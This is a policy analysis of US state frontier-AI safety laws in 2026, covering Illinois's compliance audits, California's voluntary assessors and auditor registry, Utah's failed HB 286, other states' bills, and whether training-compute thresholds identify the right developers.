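SB 315 requires an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section", which is narrower than the "safety audits of frontier AI models" described in Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Section 10 covers the framework, the transparency reports, the summaries of risk from internal use, and the ban on false statements. The auditor checks whether the developer did what Section 10 and its own framework require, whereas a safety test examines the model itself, for example by having specialists try to get weapons advice out of it.

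Suppose a developer's framework requires a 300-question biology exam before each release and treats any score below 60 percent as safe. A new model scores 55 percent, the responsible executive approves, and the company releases it. The auditor confirms that the exam took place, that the score is genuine and that the right person signed, and so reports no deviation from the framework. But if the exam is a poor measure of risk, the model might still be able to guide a novice through the laboratory work, and only someone who tested the model would find out. Conversely, a company that forgot the signature for a harmless model has deviated from its framework, though nobody is at risk.

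The audit therefore leaves developers free to choose their own rules and gives them another reason to keep those rules vague. The required assessment of internal controls partly offsets this, because an auditor has to describe who is in charge of safety and what power that person has, even if the framework lacks detail.

Two parts of Section 10 could lead auditors to look more closely at the model itself. If a developer promises in its framework to use outside experts for testing, the auditor has to check that the testing happened. The audit also covers the ban on false statements, so if a developer says its model gives no meaningful help with weapons, the auditor must form some view of whether that claim is materially misleading. Reviewing the developer's test results might be enough, since the ban exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. The act gives auditors access to "materials"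 and does not mention running the model.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification. That is accurate if "verification" means checking the company's conduct.

### Incident reports, whistleblowers and local rules

Illinois uses New York's 72-hour limit for reporting critical safety incidents, but developers must report to both the emergency agency and the Attorney General, rather than to one office as in California and New York. The Attorney General is the only official who can sue for the main civil penalty, and would not have to wait for another agency to pass the report on. Illinois kept the other states' narrow definition of an incident.

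Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists stronger internal whistleblower duties among the act's distinctive features. These duties are new compared with New York's law but nearly the same as California's, including the anonymous internal channel at large developers. As in California, the act's own whistleblower protection covers only safety staff.

Illinois differs in which employees it protects and in who can sue. The act adds reports of its own violations to the state's general Whistleblower Act, which also protects staff outside the safety team. But SB 315 creates no private right of action, so an employee who suffers retaliation has to use the Whistleblower Act. Safety staff may also report through the Attorney General's Workplace Rights Hotline. Their reports may be less confidential than the drafters intended, because the public records exemption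 refers to employee reports "made under Section 30", but the whistleblower provisions are in Section 20.

Section 35 limits home rule, the power that the Illinois constitution gives larger cities and some counties to legislate on their own affairs. The section reserves to the state only the regulation of "artificial intelligence frontier models", which is narrower than Davis Wright Tremaine's description of the act as reserving AI regulation to the state. Chicago could not require its own audit of a frontier developer, but the section does not stop it from regulating a landlord's tenant-screening software.

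### California's SB 813 and its voluntary assessors

California returned to the subject two months after Illinois acted, but took a different approach. On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two bills on outside assessment, as CIO Dive reported. Neither bill requires developers to hire an outside assessor.

SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates independent verification organizations. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) defines one as an AI auditor that the state's Government Operations Agency has designated as expert in assessing the risks of an AI system or model. Such an assessment is closer to safety testing than to the compliance audit in Illinois. SB 813 has no compute threshold, so an organization could assess a hospital's diagnostic tool as well as a frontier model.

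By 1 January 2028 the agency must publish its criteria for designating organizations and its procedures for suspending them. It must consider an organization's technical expertise, how it manages conflicts, and its independence from the company under assessment. An organization may accept payment at reasonable market rates but may not agree to payment that depends on the outcome. The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Once designated, an organization must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods, its funding and any changes to its governance.

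A developer that volunteers for an audit gains some help in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An earlier version offered much stronger protection. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), it would have created a rebuttable presumption that a developer with a certified model had exercised reasonable care, which the injured person would have had to overcome. Under the enacted text, a jury can decide how much weight to give the audit.

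The benefit also carries some risk for the developer, because a plaintiff may later obtain the assessment it commissioned, and a warning it ignored would be damaging evidence. It is also somewhat unclear which standards will count. *SB 813*, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of an earlier draft, describes a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard" that a new state commission would have written. The final law omits the commission and both standards, and largely leaves it to the agency and its working groups to identify standards.

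The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, an AI policy nonprofit, as the source of the bill. The Senate gave its final approval 37 to 0. A press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, says the law establishes independent evaluations that help keep AI safe. It also calls the framework voluntary, so the number of evaluations will depend on how many companies want them.

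### AB 1405 and the register of auditors

AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, regulates the auditors. According to the legislature's digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the matter to the Attorney General.

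Registered auditors may not seek or negotiate a job with a company while auditing it. They must refuse work if a financial, business or employment relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. This rule is broader than Illinois's because it would probably cover a large consulting contract. Earlier versions also required a 12-month gap between auditing a company and working for it, whichever came first, but the digest of the final act does not mention one. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the requirements.

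Auditors must therefore register, but AB 1405 does not require any AI company to buy an audit. The registry could still affect the audits that Illinois requires. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses internal controls "necessary for compliance with state law", which presumably means California law. An Illinois auditor will examine a framework that the developer must also follow under SB 53. On that reading, the auditor of a San Francisco laboratory would need to register in California from 2029, even though only Illinois requires the audit.

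### Whether outside audits will work

Supporters of outside checks share the California working group's concern that the public depends on what developers choose to tell it. At a hearing on AB 1405, summarized by Citizen Portal, the head of the Transparency Coalition compared AI audits to audited financial statements and said businesses would not work without audited statements. The comparison shows why investors and the public might trust a signed report more than a company's own account. It is weaker on method, because an accountant checks a balance sheet against detailed rules on what counts as revenue or debt, and AI safety has no equivalent rules.

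The California Chamber of Commerce made this objection at the same hearing. Its witness, Laura Bennett, called AB 1405 premature and warned that a registry without clear standards would encourage inconsistent audits and "breed distrust". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025) records a similar concern from the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, which said that the audit industry was still developing and that audits were costly. Most of the people best able to judge a frontier laboratory's work are employed at one or recently were, which makes independent auditors harder to find.

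Legislators have responded to the shortage of AI auditors by giving the industry time to grow. Illinois left about eighteen months between the signing and the first audits, and California left more than two years before its registry becomes compulsory. But waiting for a mature industry could mean waiting indefinitely, because few firms will train AI auditors until a law creates demand for them. Illinois's choice of a compliance audit also helps, because ordinary auditors can check whether a company followed a written procedure, with specialists needed only for particular questions. The shortage would be a much stronger reason for delay if the act required auditors to certify models as safe.

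The objection that the audited company pays its auditor is harder to answer. In Illinois the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one the next year. The ban on fees that depend on results does not remove the auditor's incentive to keep the client, and the small market strengthens that incentive. If four firms shared the audits of ten companies, each would have two or three clients, and losing one would take away a large share of its audit business. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, and Congress tightened the rules for those audits in 2002 after the collapse of Enron, which had also paid its auditor large consulting fees.

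Illinois relies on disclosure to limit the problem. The lead auditor signs the report, and readers can see the method and who did the work where the developer has not redacted them. A stronger remedy would have been for the state to choose the auditors itself and pay them through the levy mechanism it already uses for large developers. That would have required a state office able to judge auditors, which Illinois does not yet have.

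The third objection is that every outsider with access gives spies and thieves another possible route to a model's weights. The risk is modest in a compliance audit, because the auditor needs test records, access logs and minutes of release decisions, and can check how the company guards its weights without holding a copy. The on-site rules should address most of the remaining risk. They could also let an uncooperative company slow an audit down, although the company may impose them only to protect listed interests such as trade secrets and cybersecurity. The objection is stronger for safety testing of the kind SB 813 encourages, which usually requires access to the running model and sometimes to versions without safeguards.

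The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports an agency estimate that an earlier version of the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, which is a lot for a registry that may at first contain only a few firms. Registration fees are meant to help cover this cost, and auditors will presumably pass the fees on to their clients.

### Matching state laws as a national standard

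Lawyers disagree about the combined effect of three similar state statutes. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes that California, New York and Illinois have created "essentially a national framework" without federal action. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe the Illinois act as adding to a patchwork.

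OpenAI has argued for the first outcome, which it calls "reverse federalism," where states adopt matching laws that become a national standard in practice. The company also favored one set of rules for the whole country when it opposed SB 1047 in 2024, but this approach lets the states write them.

The argument is strong for documents, since one framework can satisfy every state and people in Texas can read a report published for Illinois. In effect, the strictest state on each point sets the rule for everyone, so Illinois's audit should show how a company follows the framework it uses across the country. The argument is weaker for filings and deadlines, because a company must still submit separate statements and incident reports, and pay separate fees, to different offices.

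It also depends on states continuing to copy one another. New York added a levy to California's model and Illinois added audits, so a fourth state could well add something the companies like less, such as a ban on certain releases. Matching laws don't protect developers from that, but ceiling preemption by Congress would.

Illinois has also made it harder for a weaker federal rule to replace its own. Like California, it lets a developer comply by meeting a designated federal standard, but the state may designate one only if it requires independent audits substantially equivalent to Illinois's or stricter. If Congress passed a reporting law without audits and did not preempt the states, large developers would still have to hire an auditor to comply with Illinois law.

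## Utah's HB 286 and frontier bills in other states

Democrats control the governments of California, New York and Illinois. The most prominent attempt to pass a frontier law in a Republican state was Utah's House Bill 286, the AI Transparency Act. Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican and former technology sales manager at Google, introduced it in January 2026. According to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026), the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, inspired the bill. Raine's family claims in a lawsuit that OpenAI's ChatGPT encouraged him. Fiefia therefore combined rules on catastrophic risk with rules on children's safety.

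### What HB 286 would have required

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), a House committee's substitute for Fiefia's original bill, covered developers that used at least 10^26 operations to train a model. Nearly all the duties applied only to those with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers could not mislead anyone about the risks or punish employees for reporting them, but unlike in California, they did not have to report incidents.

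HB 286 would have required large developers to publish and follow a public safety plan, Utah's name for a frontier AI framework. The plan would have had to cover the same ten subjects as California's framework and describe them "in detail", as in New York.

HB 286's incident-reporting rules were stricter than those in all three enacted laws. A developer would have had to report any theft or accidental release of a frontier model's weights within 15 days, even if nobody was hurt. It would also have had to report a loss of control that showed materially increased catastrophic risk. California, New York and Illinois require a report of either event only after death or bodily injury.

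The child protection plan applied to large frontier developers that ran a chatbot with at least a million monthly users, if minors were likely to use it. The developer had to explain how it assessed and reduced the risk that the chatbot would behave toward a minor in a way that would count as intentionally or recklessly causing injury, death or severe emotional distress if a human did it. The duty applied even if the chatbot did not run on a frontier model, so a developer could not avoid it by giving teenagers a smaller model. But a start-up with no frontier model of its own had no duties under the bill, even if it had five million teenage users. Fiefia had a separate bill for companion chatbots, HB 438.

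The bill also required developers to report each child safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. A company with hundreds of millions of users might discover many conversations that arguably caused severe distress, and the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy would have had to read the reports. The Utah Legislature's *Fiscal Note* (2026) estimated the bill's ongoing cost at about $105,000 a year, roughly enough for one employee.

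The Attorney General could have sought penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The money would have gone into an account for enforcement, but the legislature would have had to approve any spending from it.

The whistleblower provisions protected every employee of a frontier developer, whereas California's new chapter protects only safety staff. An employee who suffered retaliation could sue for an injunction, reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal costs, but one who sued without any reasonable basis might have had to pay the company's legal fees. The provisions covered only reports made to the state's AI office or through the company's internal channel, so they would not have protected an employee who went straight to the FBI.

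### How the bill died in the House

A committee voted 8 to 0 in favor of HB 286 on 27 January, with two members absent (Utah House of Representatives, 2026). The bill reached the House floor on 5 February. UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) reports that the Republican majority leader, Casey Snider, moved to "circle" it, which postpones debate without rejecting the bill.

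A week later, on 12 February, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), to the state Senate's majority leader, Kirk Cullimore. The office wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and viewed it as "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda".

The House never took up HB 286 again. It returned the bill to the Rules Committee on 3 March and struck its enacting clause on 6 March, the last day of the session, according to the action history in PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments*. The bill never reached the Senate, although Broadband Breakfast reported that it failed there. Broadband Breakfast may have confused it with HB 438, which passed the House 68 to 1 but fell three votes short in the Senate, according to KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm*.

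UPR reports that the memo came a few days before the House circled the bill, but the legislative record shows that the House circled it first. The memo therefore cannot have caused the first delay, though earlier pressure might have. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 15 February, cites a source who said that White House officials had spent the previous two weeks urging Fiefia not to move the bill forward. The memo probably did more to keep the bill from coming back. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah group that supported the bill, said in Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) that the memo caused enough "confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it".

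### The administration's reasons

The memo gave no legal argument and proposed no amendment. The bill's Senate sponsor, Michael McKell, said the White House had raised national security concerns, but he did not explain them when a reporter asked. House Speaker Mike Schultz was slightly more specific, objecting to state laws "telling the federal government around what to do on national security" (Cabrera, 2026, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*).

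The text does not support that description. It gave the federal government no duties, excluded lawful federal activity from the definition of catastrophic risk, and let developers redact anything necessary to protect national security. A better argument would be that reports about weapons capabilities are sensitive and a small state office might not keep them safe, but no official is on record making it.

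The administration objected more broadly to a patchwork of state rules, which David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had criticized repeatedly. This objection has some force against HB 286's definitions of an incident, which differed from those in other states. It has less force against the bill's safety plan requirement, because a company could have published one document for both Utah and California.

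President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws exempted child safety from the federal preemption it called for, and half of Fiefia's bill concerned children. More than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states cited that exemption in a letter to the President on 3 March, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). They asked him to ease the pressure on Utah and other states. Schultz had meanwhile promised that the House would go ahead with HB 438, which dealt only with chatbots. His promise suggests that Utah's leaders were mainly worried about HB 286's provisions on catastrophic risk.

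The order directs federal officials to act against enacted state laws, not bills, so the White House had no legal means of stopping HB 286. It could only try to persuade legislators, and it had the most influence over those in the President's own party.

### Fiefia's reply and his plans for 2027

Fiefia responded mildly, thanking the White House for its engagement and telling KUER that he saw the memo as the start of a "future partnership and dialogue". He said that transparency and clear guardrails had to be the basis of any responsible AI policy. In committee, he had argued that the bill would not interfere with how companies developed their models and would only require them to explain how they kept people safe and to report incidents.

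His opposition to the White House did not hurt him with Republican voters. On 23 June he defeated sitting state senator Dan McCay in the primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5 percent, and by late November he was senator-elect for District 18. The primary result may make other Republican legislators less afraid to sponsor similar bills, although it does not prove that voters supported HB 286, since many issues affect a primary.

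Fiefia plans to bring the bill back in the coming session. Keith reports that at a panel on 1 December he said Utah lawmakers were considering mandatory audits and how to prevent conflicts of interest when a company chooses and pays its own auditor. He also said that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states should keep authority over matters such as children's safety. Under that division, the public safety plan would eventually belong in a federal law, but he doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive one within a year.

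The state's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, has moved closer to part of the bill. In February he said that AI regulation should be left to the states, and distinguished between developing a model to compete with China and selling sexualized chatbots to children. By September he was asking Congress for a national framework with two measures that were also in HB 286, whistleblower protection and mandatory safety reports (Gehrke 2026: *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection*). A new version of the bill would still have to pass the House, where the first one stopped.

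### Michigan's test in dollars

Nebraska's LB 1083 and Tennessee's HB 1898 also combined plans for catastrophic risk and child protection, according to Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*. The *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker* lists other frontier bills in Virginia and Vermont. Michigan's bill defined its coverage differently.

The Michigan Legislature's *House Bil No. 4668* (2025), which Representative Sarah Lightner introduced on 24 June 2025, sets its thresholds by the dollar cost of computing rather than the number of operations. It covers a developer that has trained a foundation model with at least $5 million of computing and, within the preceding 12 months, has developed one or more foundation models with at least $100 million of computing in total. Both figures use market prices for cloud computing at the time.

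Because Michigan's bill counts a company's total spending on training over a year, it can cover a company that has no frontier model under California's law. At the computing price used in the earlier examples, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations costs about $28 million. A company that trained four such models in a year would spend about $111 million and come under Michigan's bill, although each model used only one-fifth of the operations California's law requires. A company could leave the bill's coverage by training little for a year, even if millions of people still used its older models.

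Botero and Zweifel-Keegan compare the bill to the first version of New York's RAISE Act. The bill also requires developers to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, but it lacks that version's ban on risky deployment. Developers would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it, and issue a public report every 90 days. If the relevant capabilities had changed, the report would have to assess the developer's most dangerous model for each type of risk, "whether deployed or not". The public would therefore learn something about unreleased models, which California covers in confidential summaries.

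Michigan's bill also requires a yearly audit, which would discourage the vague protocols that the California and Illinois laws tend to reward. The auditor would have to identify every part of the protocol that was too unclear for them to judge compliance, and the company would have to publish the auditor's report.

The Attorney General could seek up to $1 million for each violation of the main duties, as well as an injunction. The bill also allows an injunction whenever a developer's activities present an imminent critical risk, apparently even if the developer has followed its protocol and broken no other rule. Its whistleblower protections are much weaker, with a maximum fine of $500 and only 90 days for an employee to sue.

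The bill has not advanced far. LegiList's *HB 4668* lists the latest action as a referral to the House Committee on Communications and Technology on 19 March 2026. The bill's main duties were to begin on 1 January 2026, so any version that passed now would need new dates.

### Massachusetts and the return of outside evaluators

Massachusetts repeated California's path from SB 1047 to SB 53. According to the text published by the Massachusetts Legislature, state senator Barry Finegold's first bill, from January 2025, used SB 1047's test of more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs. Penalties would have ranged from 5 to 15 percent of a model's training cost, according to BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service. In October 2025 a committee replaced the bill with *Senate No. 2630* (2025), which Botero and Zweifel-Keegan say reproduces California's enacted text.

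Frontier rules then became part of a large economic development bill. The draft before the floor debate would have required large frontier developers to adopt safety frameworks and would have let the Attorney General sue over violations. It left the question of mandatory audits to a commission, according to the Massachusetts Senate's *Fact Sheet & Highlights*. The Senate passed the bill on 23 July 2026, along with $100 million for research at public universities and a rule allowing two-family homes on residential lots.

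A stricter proposal also came before the Massachusetts Senate. It would require developers to hire independent evaluators to assess their models for catastrophic risks every four months, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Illinois requires only an annual compliance audit. In August, Ryan (2026) described the lawmakers' plan in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* as the most stringent set of state safeguards in the country, which suggests that the Senate's version kept some form of the evaluation requirement. OpenAI's objection fits its support for matching state laws, since Massachusetts was proposing something the other states did not require.

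The Senate had amended a House bill, so both chambers had to agree on one text. New rules let them do so after 31 July, previously the deadline for major bills, if the bill was in a conference committee (Healy, 2026, *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*). On 2 October, Finegold was still arguing for state safeguards, though he said AI regulation should be a federal priority (Moberg, 2026, *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist*).

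### Connecticut's whistleblower rules

Connecticut enacted frontier provisions, but they cover only whistleblowers. Governor Ned Lamont signed SB 5 on 27 May 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026). Most of the act concerns other subjects, such as companion chatbots and automated hiring.

Section 2 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) has been in force since 1 October 2026. It covers anyone doing business in the state who trains, or intends to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. It bars these frontier developers from adopting or enforcing policies or contracts that allow retaliation against employees for certain reports. For reports of catastrophic risk, it protects only staff responsible for safety. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also open an anonymous internal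 reporting channel by 1 January 2027. The section does not require developers to publish a framework or report incidents to the state.

The civil penalty is at most $1,000 per violation, which would not deter a large laboratory. The Attorney General's power to seek an injunction matters more, because an appeal does not suspend the order. The section may leave a gap because it prohibits policies and contracts that permit retaliation but does not expressly prohibit a single act of retaliation by a manager. An employee who faced such an act might have to rely on Connecticut's general whistleblower law.

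### After the November 2026 elections

As far as public records show, no fourth state had enacted a full frontier law by 4 December 2026. Massachusetts had come closest. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus among the states on published safety frameworks, and includes the Michigan and Massachusetts bills in it. The bills differ much more on which developers to cover and whether to require outside checks.

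The November elections may make further laws easier to pass. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats gained six governorships, giving them 30 and their first majority since 2011, and took full control of six more state governments. The White House has less influence over Democratic legislators than it had over Utah's Republicans. But many of the winning candidates campaigned on data centers and digital surveillance, so frontier training may not be their first priority.

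Democrats also won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. None of those states has a frontier AI law to enforce, but their new attorneys general could use general consumer protection statutes against AI companies.

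## Whether computing power and revenue pick out the right developers

State legislators agree more on what frontier developers should disclose than on which companies count as frontier developers. They want to regulate the companies whose models could cause a catastrophe, but a statute needs a measurable criterion, such as computing operations, costs or revenue. The enacted laws, the failed bills and the European Union's AI Act use five main tests between them.

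| Test | Where it appears | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 operations | Basic duties in California, New York and Illinois; Connecticut's whistleblower rules | Anyone who trains at that scale, rich or poor | Developers of capable models that needed less computing |
| More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing | SB 1047; New York's bill of June 2025 | Developers of the most expensive models | The same developers, and more of the large ones as computing gets cheaper |
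| Distillation costing more than $5 million | New York's bill of June 2025 | Large laboratories that release smaller copies of their own models | Newcomers that copy someone else's model |
| More than 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Heavier duties in California, New York and Illinois | Established companies | Well-funded laboratories with few sales |
| More than 10^25 operations | EU AI Act | Many more developers, some of them well behind the leaders | Developers of efficient models, unless regulators classify those by capability |

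The revenue test counts the whole corporate group, so a supermarket chain that trained a single frontier model would have the heavier duties at once, while a laboratory with $5 billion from investors but no revenue would not. Because the test also applies with a delay, a frontier developer whose annual revenue first exceeds $500 million in 2027 becomes a large frontier developer only on 1 January 2028.

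The EU's law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The model's provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The threshold is a tenth of California's, and the duties are heavier. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a law firm's analysis, points out that EU regulators can also classify a model by its capabilities, using benchmarks and other technical tools, so a developer may gain nothing by distilling a model to get below the threshold. No enacted state law covers models on the basis of their capabilities. The drawback of doing so is that a developer cannot be sure before training whether the law will apply.

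### The case for compute thresholds

The fullest defense of compute thresholds is Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which argues that training compute is the best available measure for deciding which models deserve a regulator's attention. The paper relies on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models trained with more compute make smaller errors in predicting text. Models that make smaller errors also tend to do better on practical tasks, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or it misbehaves.

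Their other arguments were practical. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training, and so secure the weights of a large model from the start. It might be able to lower a model's benchmark score on purpose, but it can hardly cheat by using less computing, because with the same methods that makes the model worse. A cloud provider can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the model's design. Finally, the threshold spares small developers, because runs that large are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimated that the computing for a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million and for a run of 10^25 about $7 million, assuming a rental price they called rather optimistic.

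Heim and Koessler accepted that compute is a very crude proxy for risk. It correlates with prediction error, which correlates with capability, which correlates with risk, and every link is imperfect. If each quantity depends only on the one before it and the relationships are linear, three correlations of 0.8 give an overall correlation of 0.8^3, or about 0.5. They therefore wanted to use a compute threshold only as an initial filter. Companies and regulators would then test the models that crossed it, and the results would determine which safeguards the law required.

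The three state laws use the threshold in roughly this way, though they leave it to each company's own framework to define which capabilities call for safeguards. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that if the threshold in a rule of this kind catches the wrong company, that company does some unnecessary paperwork. This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds cover too much, but it does not help with a dangerous model below the threshold, about which the state learns nothing.

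### The case against them

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, concluded that the thresholds then in use were shortsighted and likely to fail. She showed that small models were regularly beating much larger ones on a public leaderboard. Aya 23 8B, for example, easily outperformed BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5 percent as many parameters. Cleaner training data and better training methods explained much of the improvement. This is indirect evidence about compute thresholds, because parameters are only one factor in the operations count, and a small model trained on a lot of text can use more computing than its size suggests. But it shows how quickly the size of older models becomes a poor guide to what new ones can do.

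Hooker also objected that no government had justified its choice of threshold. No model in use at the time exceeded 10^26 operations, so the American threshold rested on a belief about what future models could do. Researchers had a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Regulators also had not specified how to count operations well enough to prevent manipulation. She proposed resetting the threshold each year to a percentile of the models released, and using an index that combines compute with several measures of performance.

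Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had raised relevant problems but had not given enough weight to the limited role a threshold should have. Hooker also thought the relationship between compute and capability was already changing fast, while Heim and Koessler expected any shift to be gradual.

### Evidence since 2024

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates the computing used to train named models. Its list from mid-2025 contains 33 models above 10^25 operations and another 22 that might be. Only two of its estimates exceed 10^26: 4.6 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok-3, which Epoch rates as high-precision, and 1.5 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which it rates as speculative. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading general model for much of 2024, is estimated at 3.8 × 10^25.

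OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the most awkward case for the threshold. Each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much computing power as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations for pre-training if that trend had continued. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, but outperformed it on tasks such as coding and search.

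Epoch explains that until about September 2024, most developers spent roughly 100 times as much computing power on pre-training as on all later training. New reinforcement learning methods then produced "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch roughly estimates that these methods could achieve the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training could need only $20 million and $2 million.

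Whether GPT-5 fell below 10^26 operations depends on the figure for GPT-4.5, and the estimates conflict. Epoch's list gives 6.4 × 10^25, which would put both models below the threshold. GPT-5, OpenAI's best model, would then not have been a frontier model in the statutory sense when it came out. But Epoch's article uses around $200 million as an illustrative cost for GPT-4.5's pre-training, and at Heim and Koessler's price that sum buys nearly 3 × 10^26 operations. An estimate posted on the forum LessWrong, in *How to update if pre-training is dead*, implies between 3 × 10^26 and 6 × 10^26.

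Epoch expected the drop to be temporary, because developers would soon use up the gains that reinforcement learning could deliver with little computing and return to larger training runs. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more computing than GPT-4.5. If so, OpenAI's current flagship, GPT-6 Astra, is more likely to be above the threshold than GPT-5 was.

Better training methods weaken a fixed threshold even without such a break. Suppose they cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third every year. An ability that took 10^26 operations in January 2025 would then take about 1.1 × 10^25 in January 2027, little more than a tenth of the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this as the most widely discussed structural threat to rules based on compute.

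The laws also leave out computing that a model uses after training. At two operations per active parameter for each token, a model with 50 billion active parameters that makes 1,000 attempts at a problem, each a million tokens long, uses:

2 × (5 × 10^10) × 10^6 × 1,000 = 10^20 operations

That is a millionth of the threshold, and none of it counts, although picking the best of 1,000 attempts can solve problems that a single attempt would not. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that heavy computing during use could make a model below the threshold as capable as models above it. The gains flatten out, however, and a model as weak as GPT-4 might make little use of 100,000 times as much computing. A law could hardly count this computing in advance, because the total depends on how each customer uses the model.

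Open-weight models raise several of these problems at once. The LessWrong estimate puts DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2, two Chinese models from 2025 whose weights anyone can download, at about 3 × 10^24 operations each. That is 3 percent of the state threshold and below even the EU's. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes that frontier abilities will likely be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. A threshold can still be useful if the first model with a dangerous ability is usually large, because the state would then learn of the ability some months before it spreads. However, the state could do little about the models that spread it.

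Hooker was closer to the truth on timing. The change came within about a year, and one set of training methods caused much of it. Heim and Koessler's practical argument has held up better, since nobody has found another measure of capability that a developer can know before training begins. The evidence weakens the case for using the threshold to choose models more than the case for using it to choose companies, because a leading laboratory may release a flagship trained with fewer than 10^26 operations but has probably exceeded the threshold with some other model.

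That difference matters under SB 53 because the framework and the transparency reports cover only frontier models. A company that has trained one frontier model remains a frontier developer, so it must still report incidents involving that model and, if it is large, maintain a framework. But if it later releases a better model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, it does not have to publish a transparency report for that model.

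### Counting later training, and other companies' models

Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only the computing used in pre-training. They argued that fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent, that scaling laws did not cover it, and that measuring a model again after every adjustment would be a burden. California's rule, in AGORA's copy of SB 53, counts the later stages as well. The legislature's choice looks better in hindsight, because a count limited to pre-training would have missed the part that was growing fastest. In 2025 Epoch reported an estimate that developers could increase computing for reasoning training tenfold every four months, though it thought they could not keep up that pace for much more than a year.

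California's text does not specify whether the count includes the computing used to make the training data. If a teacher model with 1 trillion active parameters writes 5 trillion tokens of text for a smaller model, it performs about 10^25 operations, which is the EU's entire threshold. The EU's act includes the generation of synthetic data in the total, but only in a recital, which is an explanatory passage without binding force. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting teacher models and discarded training branches, because a developer could otherwise hide a substantial part of its work.

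Identifying the right developer is harder when one company builds on another's model. Whether a model is a frontier model depends on the total computing power used to train it, but a person is a frontier developer only if "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. Three cases show how the two definitions interact.

- Company A trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and publishes the weights. Company B fine-tunes a copy with 10^24. The result is a frontier model, but B has used only a hundredth of the required computing and is not a frontier developer. A is one, but it did not make or release the new version.
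- A trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, and B adds 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. The total of 1.2 × 10^26 makes it a frontier model. Neither company has used more than 10^26, so it appears to have no frontier developer at all.
- A and B are subsidiaries of the same group and divide the work in the same way. The statute combines affiliates' revenue but has no such rule for their computing, so on a literal reading they too would escape.

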